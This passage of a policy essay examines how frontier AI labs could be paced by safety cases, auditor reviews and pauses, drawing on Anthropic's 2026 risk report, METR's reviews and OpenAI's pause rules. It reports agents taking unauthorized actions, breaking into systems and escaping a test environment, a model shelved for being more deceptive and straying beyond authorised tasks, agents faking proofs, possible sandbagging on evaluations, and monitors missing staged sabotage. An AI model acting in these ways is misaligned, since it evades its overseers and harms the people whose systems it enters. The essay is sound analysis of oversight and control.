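3. If they find it unconvincing, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns.

The auditors judge both sides of the rule O ≥ f(C) at once. This avoids the hardest part of the other proposals, which is specifying the function f in advance. However, two groups of auditors could reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

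One of Amodei's principles for legislation is similar. ABC News reports that he would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without "corresponding improvements in safety and security". The threshold could be a number, but someone would have to judge whether the improvements were enough to match the new capabilities. Suppose the example lab's new model passes the threshold, and the lab's monitors now catch 85% of staged sabotage instead of 80%. Whether that improvement is enough depends on how much harm the new model could do in the 15% of cases that the monitors miss.

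Under Amodei's proposal, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested decisions while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants the government to have this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge the risks of their own work. The current US government might not use the power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

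Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was a rule of this kind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced the promise with more flexible responses in February 2026. One executive did not think unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it promised only to "work towards" regular outside review of these reports. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. But the change also means a critical review no longer commits Anthropic to stop.

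### The argument in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a safety case for a frontier model might look like. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as "low", though its evidence for this had weakened because models had reached the top of the company's best tests.

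The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without getting caught. Two others are that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains that many of the later claims depend on the first. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness and begins its list of limitations with the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

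Small differences in such judgements can decide whether a model is stopped. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance of a catastrophe from unknown misalignment is then at most 2% × (100% − 60%), or 0.8%. If the first figure should be 10%, the upper bound is 4%. A gate set at 1% would let the model through at 0.8% and stop it at 4%, and it's hard to see how anyone could distinguish 2% from 10% with the evidence available today.

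### METR's October review

On 20 October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They started before Anthropic announced its terms for embedded evaluators and had less access than those terms offer. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

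Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The safety arguments relied mostly on limited capabilities because those are easier to demonstrate. To show that a model has no tendency to cause harm, a company needs tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests. To show that safeguards would stop it, the company needs monitors that work even when the model tries to evade them. Showing that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe requires neither, provided the model isn't underperforming on purpose.

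This reason for agreeing is the least useful one for a pacing rule, though, because it stops applying as models improve. METR in effect found that C was still low enough for a modest O to suffice. Anthropic could oversee a more capable next model equally well and no longer deserve the same verdict.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples didn't overturn the verdict, presumably because it depended so little on monitoring. If METR had agreed because of the safeguards, the same examples might have changed its mind. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and could have learned this only from METR.

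Whether Anthropic passed depends on a standard that nobody had set. It passed if the auditor only has to think that the risk is probably low, but it surely did not if the company has to demonstrate that the risk is low.

### How much reviewing METR can do

METR has reviewed parts of several Anthropic risk reports. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The next in the table, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covered a February 2026 report that relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

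| Review | What METR had | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Drafts of the report and other material | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, partly because of limited capabilities |
| May 2026, automated research | The report and some non-public material | Very low | The report didn't adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Low | Agreed, mainly because of limited capabilities |
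| November 2026, automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Low | Agreed, but thought the early warning threshold might have been crossed |

Under a strict form of safety-case-based pacing, the May review would have halted Anthropic's development until the company produced a better argument, even if the actual risk was tiny. In practice Anthropic kept developing models and made a new argument in August.

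More access didn't remove the need for judgement. METR's staff spent about 1,100 hours at Anthropic on the November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

The number of hours needn't be an obstacle. If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed 1,100 hours of review four times a year for each of four types of risk, the work would take about 59 full-time people. That's a lot for an organisation like METR, but far fewer than the 440 evaluators the example lab alone would eventually need to read 2% of its agents' records. Everything the agents do adds to the records, while the number of safety cases depends on how many models there are.

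The time reviews take is a bigger problem. METR's November verdict covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Anthropic took the first 30 of those days to publish its own report. The example lab trains a new model every 91 days, and its agents' output doubles in 113 days. If the lab could keep working during a review that long, it would finish its next model before the auditors had ruled on the current one. Having to stop and wait would delay it for longer than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law.

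### The pauses that followed the summer's attacks

Both companies had already stopped some work in the summer after their agents broke into real systems. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). Some of this work later resumed under stronger controls, and some stayed on hold.

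Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments (OODA Loop, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). The company told Axios that it used the time to set up real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run. Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

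After its pause, OpenAI adopted a rule with specific time limits. Its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause that training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI estimates the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

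This is a sensible rule, and it clearly defaults to a pause when there is doubt. But it allows up to an hour between detection and the pause, and in Google DeepMind's simulated conference, agents faked 34 proofs in 27 minutes. The hour also starts only when a monitor detects something. And because the rule stops one run at a time, it doesn't limit how fast the company advances.

### The three stops of autumn 2026

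| Stop | What the company had observed | Who decided | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, September | An agent escaped from a test environment | OpenAI | OpenAI's decision to resume |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in its own alignment tests | OpenAI | A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No specific incident | Anthropic | January, or later if safety progress disappoints |

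The first of these stops was a response to an escape, and none was a response to a published oversight figure. An escape is easy to understand and hard to dispute, but it comes after oversight has failed. A company that waits for an escape before slowing down is relying on the first one being survivable.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to a gate based on measurement. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

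OpenAI acted here before any public disaster, at some commercial cost. But alignment tests measure how a model behaves and give little evidence of how well people can check it. A badly behaved model raises the amount of oversight needed, f(C), but the tests don't show whether O had fallen short of that amount or by how much. OpenAI also released a successor within about two months, so the decision didn't stop its progress for long.

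Anthropic's delay is the most deliberate of the three. Amodei postponed pretraining of the next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision, and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A company can stop early if, like Anthropic, it doesn't wait for proof of danger. But "satisfied" is no more exact than the "adequate time" in Amodei's September essay, and Anthropic itself decides whether its progress is satisfactory.

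### Why six weeks might gain two or three days

Lifland's median estimate is that the pretraining delay alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, and he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If he is right, each day of delay postpones them by about 5% to 7% of a day. The effect is small because of the software overhang. When the run begins in January, Anthropic's researchers can use everything they have learned since November.

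Amodei calls the six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. Both men may be right. Anthropic's next product could reach customers six weeks late, which matters in a close commercial race, while its models become dangerous hardly any later. But a company that reaches those capabilities only days later also loses little of its lead in reaching them.

Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a newly listed share can rise for many reasons.

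The estimate measures only the gain in time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to greatly improve its security and monitoring, the delay could be worth far more than three days. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how well the monitoring worked in November and in January. Publishing the share of staged sabotage that the monitoring caught in each month would be a good start.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wants predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions like these. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, but only until the industry has shared safety requirements that auditors, governments or international organisations can back.

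### Westover's case against safety cases

Westover thinks it would be a mistake to block only the dangerous deployments, even if a magic box always correctly predicted whether deploying a particular model would directly cause harm. He compares this plan to driving toward a cliff and braking only at the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, in case the brakes work less well than expected.

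His other reasons are more specific to AI:

- A company close to building a dangerous model already has most of the recipe. Thieves could take it and build the model themselves, even if the company never would.
- Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now proves that it is serious, and leaves more time for an international agreement.
- If bad behaviour can get a model blocked, the company has a reason to keep it away from tasks where it might behave badly, such as cybersecurity tests. People would then know less about what the model can do.

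Amodei's version answers some of these objections. It covers training as well as deployment and would also require a company to improve its security, so theft is a weaker objection to his plan than to one that covers only deployment. A regulator could also set the thresholds well below the point of danger. But the time METR needed for its reviews supports Westover's point about brakes, because a lab can make a lot of progress before its auditors finish a review.

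The more serious objection is that auditors could approve safety cases that don't show a model is safe. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while facing strong pressure to let progress continue. The companies would then carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval. He also fears favouritism, because arguments this complicated make it hard to write one standard and apply it equally to everyone.

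METR's October review offers some support for both sides. Mowshowitz summarizes it in a heading as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low, and a company could easily quote the second half without the first. But METR published its harshest criticism under terms that let Anthropic veto it. Those terms haven't yet been tested in a difficult case, because METR thought the risk was low. It would take much more nerve to tell a company that has just raised $81 billion from investors that it can't train its next model.

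Westover also worries that safety cases could halt a company for too long and let an adversary catch up. This is consistent with his complaint that they stop companies too late, because a judgement without a sound method can err in either direction. Until researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment, he would prefer blunt limits, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research. Such limits don't require anyone to be right about how dangerous a particular model is.

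### What judgement can do that a number can't

A regulator who counted only computing power, safety staff or evaluator hours would have had no reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A compute cap applies equally to an honest model and a deceptive one that use the same amount of computing power. People had to examine Astra's behaviour to see the difference.

Auditors and companies can also consider problems that have no accepted unit of measurement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's summer incidents to a failure of operational security and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A competent auditor would want evidence that the company had fixed all three problems before it trained a stronger model, even if no one could score them.

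A lab can also satisfy a numerical rule by relabelling more easily than it can satisfy an auditor. The example lab can classify a capabilities project as safety research, or merge several training runs into one, and still satisfy the formula. An auditor who suspects a trick can ask for different evidence. For example, the lab passes a 10% floor on safety staff at the end of the year, but an auditor who saw that agent output per safety worker had grown 8.3-fold would ask who was checking that output.

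Companies can also influence a judgement by choosing the auditor, selecting the evidence or describing it favourably. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back. Anthropic wrote in the letter that its summer incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, rather than a sign of misaligned goals. Its August account was less reassuring. Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. If a company can describe the same events so differently, its auditors need to see the original records as well as its summary.

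Much also depends on how inconclusive evidence is handled. In August, according to an article published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, OpenAI found that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, a capability level that calls for stricter security. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for proof. In October, METR found that Anthropic's report wasn't enough to confidently rule out misalignment, and Anthropic was free to continue.
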